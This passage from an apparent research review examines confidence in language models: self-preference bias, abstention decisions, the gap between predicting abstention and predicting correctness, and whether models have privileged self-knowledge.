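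In the preprint's main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. A second prompt repeated each question and showed either Gemma's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also included advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the calibrated probabilities of the two answer letters rather than asking Gemma to rate it. They tracked its confidence in its first choice even when it switched to the other option.

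The trials with no advice differed only in whether Gemma could see its answer, so they give the clearest comparison. When the answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence differed from that of an ideal Bayesian observer by an average of 0.001. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high, and it never changed its answer.

Gemma did more than copy its earlier answer. In a separate task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer shown in 74.5% of these trials, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer. The effect also did not depend on facts stored in the model's weights, since it was about as large when the cities were invented and the prompt listed all their latitudes.

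The ideal observer in this comparison gives no weight to seeing the first answer, so any increase in confidence counts as overconfidence. But a second-order observer could reasonably give it some weight, since the answer is a clue to what the earlier computation found.

But there is a limit to how much Gemma's first choice should raise its confidence. The researchers designed the task so that Gemma would be right about 75% of the time. Suppose its average confidence in its first choice is also 0.75, and it treats that choice as independent evidence that is 75% reliable. The odds that the choice is right rise from 3:1 to 9:1, which raises confidence from 0.75 to 0.90. If confidence varies around the same average, the average increase is smaller than 0.15. It is smaller still if the two passes make the same mistakes, as they often will when the same network performs both. The observed increase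 of 0.21 is therefore larger than the first choice justifies as evidence.

The source of the answer also had the opposite effect from what a Bayesian account predicts. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed its answer about equally often whether that first answer was shown (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). In Fleming and Daw's model, a choice is more informative when its errors are less correlated with the evaluator's. Another model's answer should therefore influence Gemma more than its own, unless Gemma has evidence that the other model is much less accurate.

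Other models similarly favor their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on multiple-choice questions. They presented each of the four options in turn, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but it reached 315% when each appeared as the model's own. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias.

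At most one of the four options could have been the model's real choice, so the models were mostly responding to the label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking for a rating, which made the ratings better calibrated. They report calibration error but not AUROC, so the change may have lowered confidence without making the ratings better at identifying errors.

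Tsui found a possible mechanism in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tsui computed the average difference between a model's activations for errors in its own reply and for the same errors in a user's message, which gave a direction in the residual stream. Steering along this direction made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The two conditions also differ in where the error appears in the conversation, so Tsui attributes the effect to conversational role and not specifically to authorship.

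A model that prefers its own answers can still give too much weight to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after contrary advice by about 2.6 times as much as the ideal observer would. After supportive advice, it raised its confidence by close to the ideal amount. A user who disputes an answer could therefore lower the model's confidence far more than the objection warrants.

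### The accounts that remain

The verdicts are hard to explain with a pure first-order account, because they distinguish right answers from wrong ones in ways the average log-probability does not. Treating them as a noisy read-out of the same signal doesn't help, since noise can't add information. Part of the difference could still come from how the researchers measured the first-order signal, because log-probability confidence splits an answer's probability among its possible wordings.

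A post-decisional account explains the verdicts without a separate evaluator. Once the answer is complete, the network processes the question again with the answer in view, and this extra computation catches some errors. The account doesn't predict that a model will become more confident when it sees its own answer. But that increase behaves like a bias rather than an inference from evidence, so it is compatible with any of the accounts.

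Fleming and Daw's second-order model also fits the verdicts, but the choice effect adds little support for it. The model allows an observer to have false beliefs about its own reliability, and with the right false beliefs it could reproduce almost any bias.

Predicting correctness would distinguish these two accounts better, because log-probabilities should improve the prediction beyond the strength of the verdict only if the second-order account is right. Kumaran and colleagues ran a related test on the wrong answers, but they predicted Gemma's verdict instead of correctness. They found that log-probabilities added nothing to stated confidence, which does not show whether log-probabilities contain extra information about correctness.

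## Testing whether confidence tracks correctness or willingness to commit

Animals cannot rate their confidence, so researchers infer it from whether they stand by a choice. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys could give up a risky answer for a smaller, certain reward, and Lak and colleagues' rats could stop waiting for a reward and start a new trial. In these experiments opting out is the measure of confidence, with no separate rating to compare it with. A language model can rate its answer first and decide later whether to withhold it. Researchers can then check whether the rating predicts correctness better than it predicts the model's decision to withhold the answer.

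### Choosing to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual question set, with four options for each question. The wrong options vary in plausibility. For a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, they range from a plausible name to "Golden Gate". The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

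In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. To improve calibration, the researchers divided the logits by a constant fitted on 1,000 other questions. Log-probability confidence was the resulting probability of the chosen option. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed each model its answer and had the model rate it on the ten-category scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

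In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, only slightly more than the 63.7% it got right when it had to answer everything. Log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-4o. If its values for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, withholding the same number of answers, starting with the least confident, would have raised accuracy to about 82%.

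The researchers modelled abstention as a soft threshold on confidence:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}, \qquad C_{50} = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

*C* is the model's confidence in Phase 1, and *D* is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly. With log-probability confidence as the only predictor, the fit for GPT-4o gave an intercept of β<sub>0</sub> = 2.75 and a coefficient on confidence of β<sub>C</sub> = −4.87. The predicted chance of abstaining is 69% at a confidence of 0.4 and 16% at 0.9. The paper gives 77% as GPT-4o's *C*<sub>50</sub>, the confidence at which it abstains half the time, but these coefficients put it at 56%.

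Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, but left most of the variation unexplained. The pseudo-R² was 0.11, where 0 is no better than a constant guess and 1 is a perfect fit.

### Steering abstention

Phase 3 tested whether changing Gemma's confidence changes how often it abstains. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma's answer was much more probable than abstaining (0.64 and 0.12 on average) and 25 on which it was only slightly more probable (0.29 and 0.27). All 50 answers were correct. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

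Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to divide this effect between two routes. Steering might move probability from the abstain option to the real answers, or change the rule that links confidence to abstention. They attribute 67.1% to the first route and 26.2% to the second, and conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

The measure of the first route makes this conclusion almost unavoidable:

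$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i \le 4} C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Gemma always produced its most probable token, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had a higher probability than every answer. *M*<sub>1</sub> is the change in the gap between these probabilities, so it would account for much of the effect whatever the steering vector represented. The vector has a similar problem, because the researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how much Gemma favoured abstaining. The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but that direction could represent reluctance to answer as easily as doubt about the answer.

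In Phase 4, the researchers prompted the models to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold and fell as Phase 1 confidence increased. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its log-probability confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

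For all four models, in both Phase 2 and Phase 4, log-probability confidence and stated confidence each improved the prediction of abstention when the other was already included. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, either measure with the control variables gave a pseudo-R² of about 0.15, and the two together gave 0.22. Yet stated confidence was worse at identifying right answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence.

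Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a second-order signal that contributes to the decision. But a signal can help predict what a model will do without helping predict whether it is right. In Gemma, a probe trained to detect correctness just before the answer did not help predict abstention once both confidence measures were known (AUROC 0.51).

### The decision–truth gap

In his later study, Kumaran compared the two predictions directly. Each model answered a question and rated its answer without any mention of abstention. A new prompt then showed it the question and answer and asked it to either give the answer to a user or abstain. The four models that answered without reasoning were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The four reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on.

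For each confidence signal, the decision–truth gap is:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's category ratings predicted its later decision to answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.80, but predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of only 0.53, a gap of +0.26 before rounding. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, the average gap for stated confidence was +0.16. The average gap for log-probability confidence was close to zero. When Kumaran removed a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry", GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but its ratings still predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness.

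Stated confidence (category ratings) and log-probability confidence predicted abstention about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73 across the four non-reasoning models and two tests. For correctness, the averages were 0.59 and 0.71. The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness is therefore larger for stated confidence, mainly because it is worse at identifying right answers.

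### Two accounts of the gap

Kumaran considers two explanations. In one, stated confidence *V* is a noisy reading of a truth signal *z*<sub>T</sub>, which tends to be higher for right answers. In the other, *V* also contains a commitment component *z*<sub>D</sub> that is unrelated to correctness:

$$V = z_T + \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad V = z_T + z_D$$

In both accounts, the model abstains when *V* falls below a threshold, and both produce a positive gap. Suppose a model's ratings are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.72, because many answers rated 0.6 are right and some rated 0.9 are wrong. If the model abstains whenever its rating is below 0.7, the ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap is +0.28, even though the ratings estimate correctness accurately and contain no commitment component.

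If the same model abstained at random, its ratings would have an AUROC of 0.5 for abstention and a gap of −0.22. The gap depends on how closely the decision to abstain follows the signal, so a gap near zero, like that of log-probability confidence, does not prove that a signal measures only evidence for the truth.

### What remains after removing log-probability confidence

To separate the accounts, Kumaran used log-probability confidence *L* as a stand-in for the truth signal. For each model and test, he fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from *L*, then kept the part the line missed:

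$$r = V - (a + bL)$$

If the line predicts a rating of 0.75 for an answer and the model gives 0.95, the remainder is +0.20. He expected the remainder to predict neither abstention nor correctness if it was only noise, and to predict only abstention if it contained a commitment component.

The table gives the results for category ratings. The last two columns are AUROCs for the remainder.

| Model and test | Gap, stated confidence | Gap, log-probability confidence | Remainder, abstention | Remainder, correctness |
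|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.14 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | +0.26 | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.10 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | +0.10 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | +0.02 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

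After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability confidence could explain, the rest predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of log-probability confidence that stated confidence could explain, the rest predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

The results vary more than the medians suggest. On SimpleQA, log-probability confidence also had a clear gap for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. The remainder of GPT-4o's category ratings barely predicted abstention, but its ratings from 0 to 100 gave a stronger result (0.68).

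Several of the correctness values are below 0.5, so answers with a lower remainder were more often right. Kumaran treats this reversal as strong evidence against the noisy-truth account, but the subtraction alone can produce it. Suppose Gemma rates two answers "Almost certain", with log-probability confidence of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. The line predicts a higher rating for the first, so the first has a smaller remainder, even though it is more likely to be right. Such ties are common because there are only ten categories.

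In an extreme case of this problem, Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 to almost 99% of its valid MMLU-Pro answers, so the ratings contained almost no information. Their remainder still had an AUROC of 0.22 for correctness, close to the 0.21 that would result from reversing the ranking by log-probability confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.79.

Ties lower the AUROC for abstention too, because log-probability confidence predicts both abstention and correctness. The remainder still predicts abstention, so that half of the result is sound. The figures for correctness are probably too low. A regression that predicts correctness from all the signals together avoids this problem, and stated confidence also added little there. Log-probability confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, while either form of stated confidence added a median of 2%. The exceptions were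 category ratings on MMLU-Pro, which added 13% for Gemma 3 and 11% for Qwen 3.

### Whether log-probabilities measure the evidence

The residual analysis assumes that log-probability confidence reasonably measures the evidence for an answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, with tasks like those in animal experiments, such as deciding which of two patches has higher contrast. Their measure was the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. Because a model gives the same output for the same image, they varied irrelevant details of the images to imitate the noise in an animal's senses.

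In Qwen 2.5 7B, answers with a larger logit difference were more often right, even among images of equal difficulty. The logit difference also showed the X-pattern: as contrast increased, it grew on correct trials and shrank on errors. It therefore behaved like the internal sample in signal detection theory. In complex visual reasoning, it still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. It is uncertain how far the result extends to trivia and academic questions, which have no contrast setting that an experimenter can adjust.

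Log-probability confidence is an imperfect predictor of correctness on those questions, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, but this gives little reason to think that stated confidence adds information about correctness. If the ratings contained evidence that the log-probabilities missed, the remainder would help predict correctness, and there is little sign that it does.

### Commitment, shared error or mistaken belief

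The noisy-truth account has a more serious problem. Kumaran expects its noise not to predict abstention, but in that account the model abstains by comparing the noisy rating with a threshold, so noise that lowers the rating makes abstention more likely. The remainder would then predict abstention but not correctness, as in the commitment account. Kumaran's prediction holds only if the noise affects the rating alone and the decision follows a cleaner signal. The analysis can show that ratings and decisions share something unrelated to correctness, but not what it is.

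The gap may come from the prompts. The confidence and abstention prompts open with the same sentence and show the model its earlier answer, whereas log-probability confidence is measured before there is an answer to show. Models tend to become more confident when they see an answer labelled as their own. If this effect is stronger for some questions than for others, it would change both the stated rating and the decision whether to abstain, but not log-probability confidence. Measuring P(True) with the answer in view would give a probability-based signal from a similar prompt. If P(True) also had a large gap, the shared format would be a better explanation than anything special about stated ratings.

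Stated confidence may also be an ordinary but poor estimate of correctness. A model that firmly believes a falsehood will rate it highly and stand by it, so its confidence will follow its decisions more closely than the truth, as a mistaken person's would. Kumaran accepts that an estimate doesn't have to be accurate to count as confidence, and describes stated confidence as a "behaviour-facing confidence signal". Under that description, it is hard to test whether stated confidence reflects readiness to commit or a sincere but inaccurate belief.

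### The state after the answer in Gemma 4

Kumaran looked for the same pattern in activations. He trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B at the post-answer position, before the abstention prompt appeared. One predicted whether the model would later abstain and reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38. The other predicted whether the answer was right and reached only 0.66. The figures for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64. In Gemma 4, the first probe's scores fell into two separate groups. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the trials, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. Whether the model would abstain seems to have been largely determined before the abstention prompt.

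The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is limited evidence that Gemma's internal state tracks willingness to commit rather than correctness. Even a state that only estimated correctness would probably predict whether Gemma abstains better than whether its answer is right. Abstaining depends entirely on Gemma's own computation, so its state can in principle predict that decision almost perfectly. But no probe can recover facts that Gemma lacks, which limits how well its state can predict correctness.

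Kumaran argues that the commitment signal forms mostly after the answer, because a probe at the last token of the question predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.68. But at that token the model had not yet processed the answer options. In the four-phase study, Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3 between the options and the answer, and the activations there predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even after controlling for both confidence measures. Much of the signal may therefore form as the model compares the options.

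The steering experiment is stronger than the one in the four-phase study, because Kumaran built the vectors from activations recorded without an abstain option. One vector separated answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other separated answers with high and low log-probability confidence. From each he removed the component that pointed along the other:

$$v_{\text{stated, only}} = v_{\text{stated}} - (v_{\text{stated}} \cdot \hat{v}_{\text{log-prob}})\,\hat{v}_{\text{log-prob}}$$

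Here *v̂* is the vector scaled to length 1. He then steered Gemma 4 at the last token of the abstention prompt on 200 questions. Pushing towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained to begin with. The part specific to log-probability confidence also changed the abstention rate.

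A direction linked to stated confidence can therefore influence the decision without using the log-probability direction. It may still carry information about correctness, since two perpendicular directions can both help predict the same thing. The test compared steered runs with unsteered ones, so steering with a random vector of equal strength would be a useful control. In Gemma 3, the two original vectors were too similar for this test, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer where abstention was easiest to decode.

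### Reasoning models

The four reasoning models took the same test on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, hard graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam. Their written reasoning stayed in the prompt when they rated their answers and when they chose whether to abstain. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 model-dataset pairs, with a median of +0.16.

Log-probabilities are a poor measure of evidence in these models. Once a model has reasoned its way to an option, the preceding text usually makes that option almost certain, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The uncertainty was in earlier steps, where a different choice would have led to another answer. Kumaran tried to measure some of this uncertainty by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the model's current answer. On the SuperGPQA questions, Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled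 on an option by that point, and its probabilities barely predicted correctness (AUROC 0.52). Measuring after the reasoning ended gave an AUROC of 0.58.

Log-probability confidence was available for only seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those, stated confidence identified right answers better. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, the AUROCs were 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for log-probability confidence. Removing such a weak signal from the ratings leaves most of their information about correctness intact, so the residual analysis can't separate correctness from willingness to commit here. Agreement among samples, each with a complete chain of reasoning, would be a better proxy for the evidence but would take much more computation.

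Podolak and Verma's results suggested that a reasoning model may base its rating on the reasoning text it has written. If it bases the decision to abstain on the same text, part of the gap may also come from the reasoning.

### A separate signal that adds little accuracy

In their study of how models compute stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that the post-answer state explained much in Gemma's ratings that the log-probabilities did not, and took this as a sign of "a richer answer-quality evaluation". The residual analysis suggests another reading, that a signal can be separate from the evidence behind a choice without being a better guide to the truth. The part beyond the log-probabilities affects behaviour, but in the non-reasoning models it does little to predict which answers are right.

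Kumaran still regards stated confidence as resembling a second-order signal, because it forms after the choice and overlaps only partly with log-probability confidence. Fleming and Daw's framework allows this, since it includes biased or noisy evaluators. But a signal's value for catching mistakes depends on how much it improves predictions of correctness when the other signal is already known. Log-probability confidence greatly improved predictions based on stated confidence, while stated confidence added very little to predictions based on log-probability confidence. A first-order account with a noisy read-out predicts this result, except that here the noise also predicts what the model will do.

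The conflict with the error-detection results may be smaller than it seems. Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts on its trivia answers contained information about correctness that the average log-probability lacked. But those answers were free text, so their log-probabilities also depended on the wording. In a multiple-choice test, the option probabilities cover every possible answer, so they measure the first-order signal more completely and leave less for a later evaluation to add. Comparing Gemma's verdicts and ratings on the same questions in both formats would show whether its self-evaluation adds information or only seems to because the average log-probability is a weaker measure.

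### When errors become more costly

If stated confidence expresses readiness to commit, it should at least agree with what the model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that it often does not. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would cost λ points, and abstaining would score zero. A model with confidence *c* should answer only if its expected score is at least zero:

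$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 when a wrong answer loses 1 point and 0.91 when it loses 10. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but the models kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, yet its decisions matched the rule on only 26% of questions. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Applying the rule externally to the models' stated confidence raised the average score of each of the ten models.

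These results are compatible with a large decision–truth gap, because AUROC does not depend on where the threshold lies. A model may abstain on the answers it rates lowest and still abstain far too rarely. GPT-4o did respond to thresholds stated in the prompt in the four-phase study, but here the models had to work out the threshold from the penalty.

Stated confidence also stayed flat as the penalty rose. But the penalties barely changed how willing the models were to answer, so this is only weak evidence against the view that confidence tracks willingness to commit. A better test would use a change known to affect abstention, such as the cautionary wording that doubled GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA. Kumaran collected the confidence ratings before the models saw either version of that prompt, so the wording could not have affected them. If GPT-4o rated the same answers lower after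 reading the warning to play safe, its ratings would depend partly on its willingness to commit. The test would have to omit the warning's statement that some questions have no correct answer, because that gives the model a reason to doubt the answer itself.

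## Comparing models to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty

A model can give low confidence ratings to its wrong answers without knowing anything about itself. If questions about obscure awards are hard for every model, a low rating on such a question could come from general knowledge of which questions are hard. Another model could then have given the same rating to the first model's answer.

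Researchers therefore ask whether a model has privileged access, meaning it can predict its own performance better than an outsider with the same information. The outsider is usually another model that sees the same question, and sometimes the same answer.

*Generalized Correctness Models* shows how this comparison can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which MMLU questions each model had answered correctly. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. A model that knows more about a subject is better at judging any model's answers, so Llama could have had some private information about its own answers and still predicted its results less accurately than Qwen.

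Testing both models in both directions largely removes this problem. If AUROC(A→B) measures how well model A predicts model B's correctness, the average private advantage is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\mathrm{AUROC}(A{\to}A)+\mathrm{AUROC}(B{\to}B)-\mathrm{AUROC}(A{\to}B)-\mathrm{AUROC}(B{\to}A)\bigr]$$

Suppose model A scores 0.70 at predicting its own results and 0.68 at predicting B's, while model B scores 0.80 on its own results and 0.76 on A's. B predicts A's results better than A does, but the private advantage is still +0.03. B's greater general skill raises both of its scores, but it cancels out because the calculation adds B's score on itself and subtracts its score on A.

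### Private information in hidden states

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own hidden states, and others used another model's. They recorded these states at the end of each question in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Across all the questions, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's. But the two models being compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that detected whether one model knew the answer would usually be right about the other too. The researchers therefore tested the same probes on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. A model's own states now did better on factual questions, for all three models and all three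 datasets, but not on mathematics problems.

The factual advantage is small, averaging 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC across layers after the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the outsiders. The reported figures imply that the probes on a model's own states scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the advantage reflects each model's success at retrieving a particular fact.

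Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any sign in its hidden states that it knows the answer is now misleading evidence about whether the other model does. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret. But such a sign would be private information about the outsider, so the result still suggests that hidden states contain private information, though it does not show that the models use it.

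### A shared scale of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could correctly answer questions from six benchmarks covering facts, academic subjects, legal contracts, mathematics and scientific programming. The models answered yes or no before attempting each question. The factual benchmark, SQuAD, normally supplies a passage containing the answer, but here the models judged whether they could answer without it.

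The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that could explain many correlated responses:

1. For each pair of models, they counted how often both said yes, both said no, or the two differed.
2. They treated each yes as a hidden level of confidence that had crossed the model's own threshold, and estimated how closely the two models' hidden levels were correlated.
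3. From all these correlations, they extracted the main underlying scales, or factors, and calculated how much of the variation each explained.

Suppose ten questions run from easiest to hardest. Model A says yes to the first seven and model B to the first four. Their disagreement on question 6 isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because both models rank the questions identically and A has a lower threshold for saying yes. If the answers reflected each model's own strengths, B would also say yes to some questions that A said no to.

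One factor explained 55% of the variation in confidence on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual tasks, models largely share one scale of difficulty and differ in their thresholds. The legal benchmark fits this description less well because its first two factors explained 36% and 31%. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, the data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those factors as exploratory.

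### Whether differences in confidence predict differences in performance

The researchers next checked whether the more confident model in a pair performed better. When model A signals confidence on a question and model B does not, the result supports self-knowledge if only A is right and counts against it if only B is right. If both are right or both are wrong, the question provides no evidence either way. The researchers summarized the results with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems.

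Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. A weak model that always answers no will look well calibrated beside a strong model that always answers yes, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench, a set of competition mathematics problems.

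They also calculated the correlation between the shared scale of confidence and a shared scale of performance. They did this for all questions, then again after removing those that more than 90% of the models got right, got wrong, said yes to, or said no to.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| OmniMath | 0.43 | 0.08 |
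| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MathBench | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Models can therefore recognise very easy and very hard questions, but their confidence is much less informative about the ones in between. Part of the fall in correlation is a statistical effect of removing the extremes. If the filter halved the spread of one of the two scores, a correlation of 0.59 would drop to about 0.34 even if the underlying relationship stayed the same. The correlation barely changed (0.36 to 0.34), however, when models that had solved a MathBench problem with the help of a partial solution judged whether they could have solved it without that help.

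This analysis tests whether the models' shared sense of difficulty is accurate. Comparing pairs of models is a better test of self-knowledge, and mathematics was the main exception in that comparison. On MathBench, tau averaged 0.072 and did not shrink among models of similar accuracy. The effect came from pairs in which only one model was trained in step-by-step reasoning (median 0.129). Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

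They exclude this from metacognition, which they define as judging a capability without exercising it. That is a reasonable way to isolate self-knowledge, though a trial attempt can still produce a useful forecast. They also take the lack of a significant effect between two reasoning models as support for their explanation. But when two models solve mostly the same problems, there are few cases where the more confident one could do better, so the test may have had little power.

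### What a yes or no before the attempt can miss

A yes-or-no answer hides most differences in confidence. If A would give itself a 95% chance and B a 60% chance, both say yes, and the pair contributes nothing to tau even if A is right and B is wrong. To get a finer measure, Moran and Whiting sampled one or two models on each benchmark 20 times per question and used the share of yes answers. In six of seven cases, the average of all 20 models' single answers still predicted a model's success better than the model's own share of yes answers did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROCs were 0.75 for the average and 0.62 for the model's own answers. However, the average is a hard baseline to beat, because averaging over 20 models cancels much of the noise in individual judgements.

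Timing also matters, because a forecast made before answering can't reveal errors that a model can detect only after it has answered, as Gemma did with some of its trivia answers.

A model's written reasoning may also contain information about its chance of success that its yes-or-no answer leaves out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as length and the number of hedging words. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on the legal benchmark, the classifier predicted the model's success with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own yes-or-no answers. Using only the question features, it reached 0.66, so much of its performance came from recognising which questions were hard.

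### Games that do not ask for a rating

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Christopher Ackerman avoided self-reports by designing two games in which a model does better if it uses knowledge about itself. He tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate performed on earlier questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. Passing is like abstaining, except that its value depends on how good the teammate is. Ackerman measured how closely a model's choices followed its own earlier results on the same questions, after controlling for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty.

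Many models delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation between error and delegation never exceeded 0.3. The entropy of a model's earlier answer probabilities predicted delegation better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model, which still leaves about three-quarters of the remaining variation unexplained. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

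The controls don't fully rule out a shared scale of difficulty as the explanation. For models that expose token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for each model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. But what is hard for people may differ from what is hard for language models. If GPT-4o's entropy predicted Grok's choices as well as Grok's own entropy did, the games would show that models use question difficulty, but not that they have self-knowledge. Adding another model's entropy as a control would test this.

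In the Second Chance Game, the prompt tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said. Since any new wording can change an answer, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral prompt saying that the answer had been lost:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{changes in the game} - \text{changes with the neutral prompt}}{1 - \text{changes with the neutral prompt}}$$

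A model that changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% with the neutral prompt has a lift of 0.375. A model that predicted itself perfectly would have a lift of 1, and the best models reached about 0.5.

When models did change their answers, many moved to their second choice. In the interim report *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, GPT-4o did this in 73% of its changes on factual questions, while a random choice among the other three options would give 33%. Ackerman found that only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of the alternative explanations he tested could account for.

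Another possible explanation is that a model avoids whichever option looks most obvious, which another model could also identify. Models also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain, although a confident answer should be the easiest to predict and avoid. The instruction may just have tipped close decisions towards the model's second choice. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by picking questions on which two models had given different wrong answers and checking whether each model avoids its own.

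### Reports of planted activations

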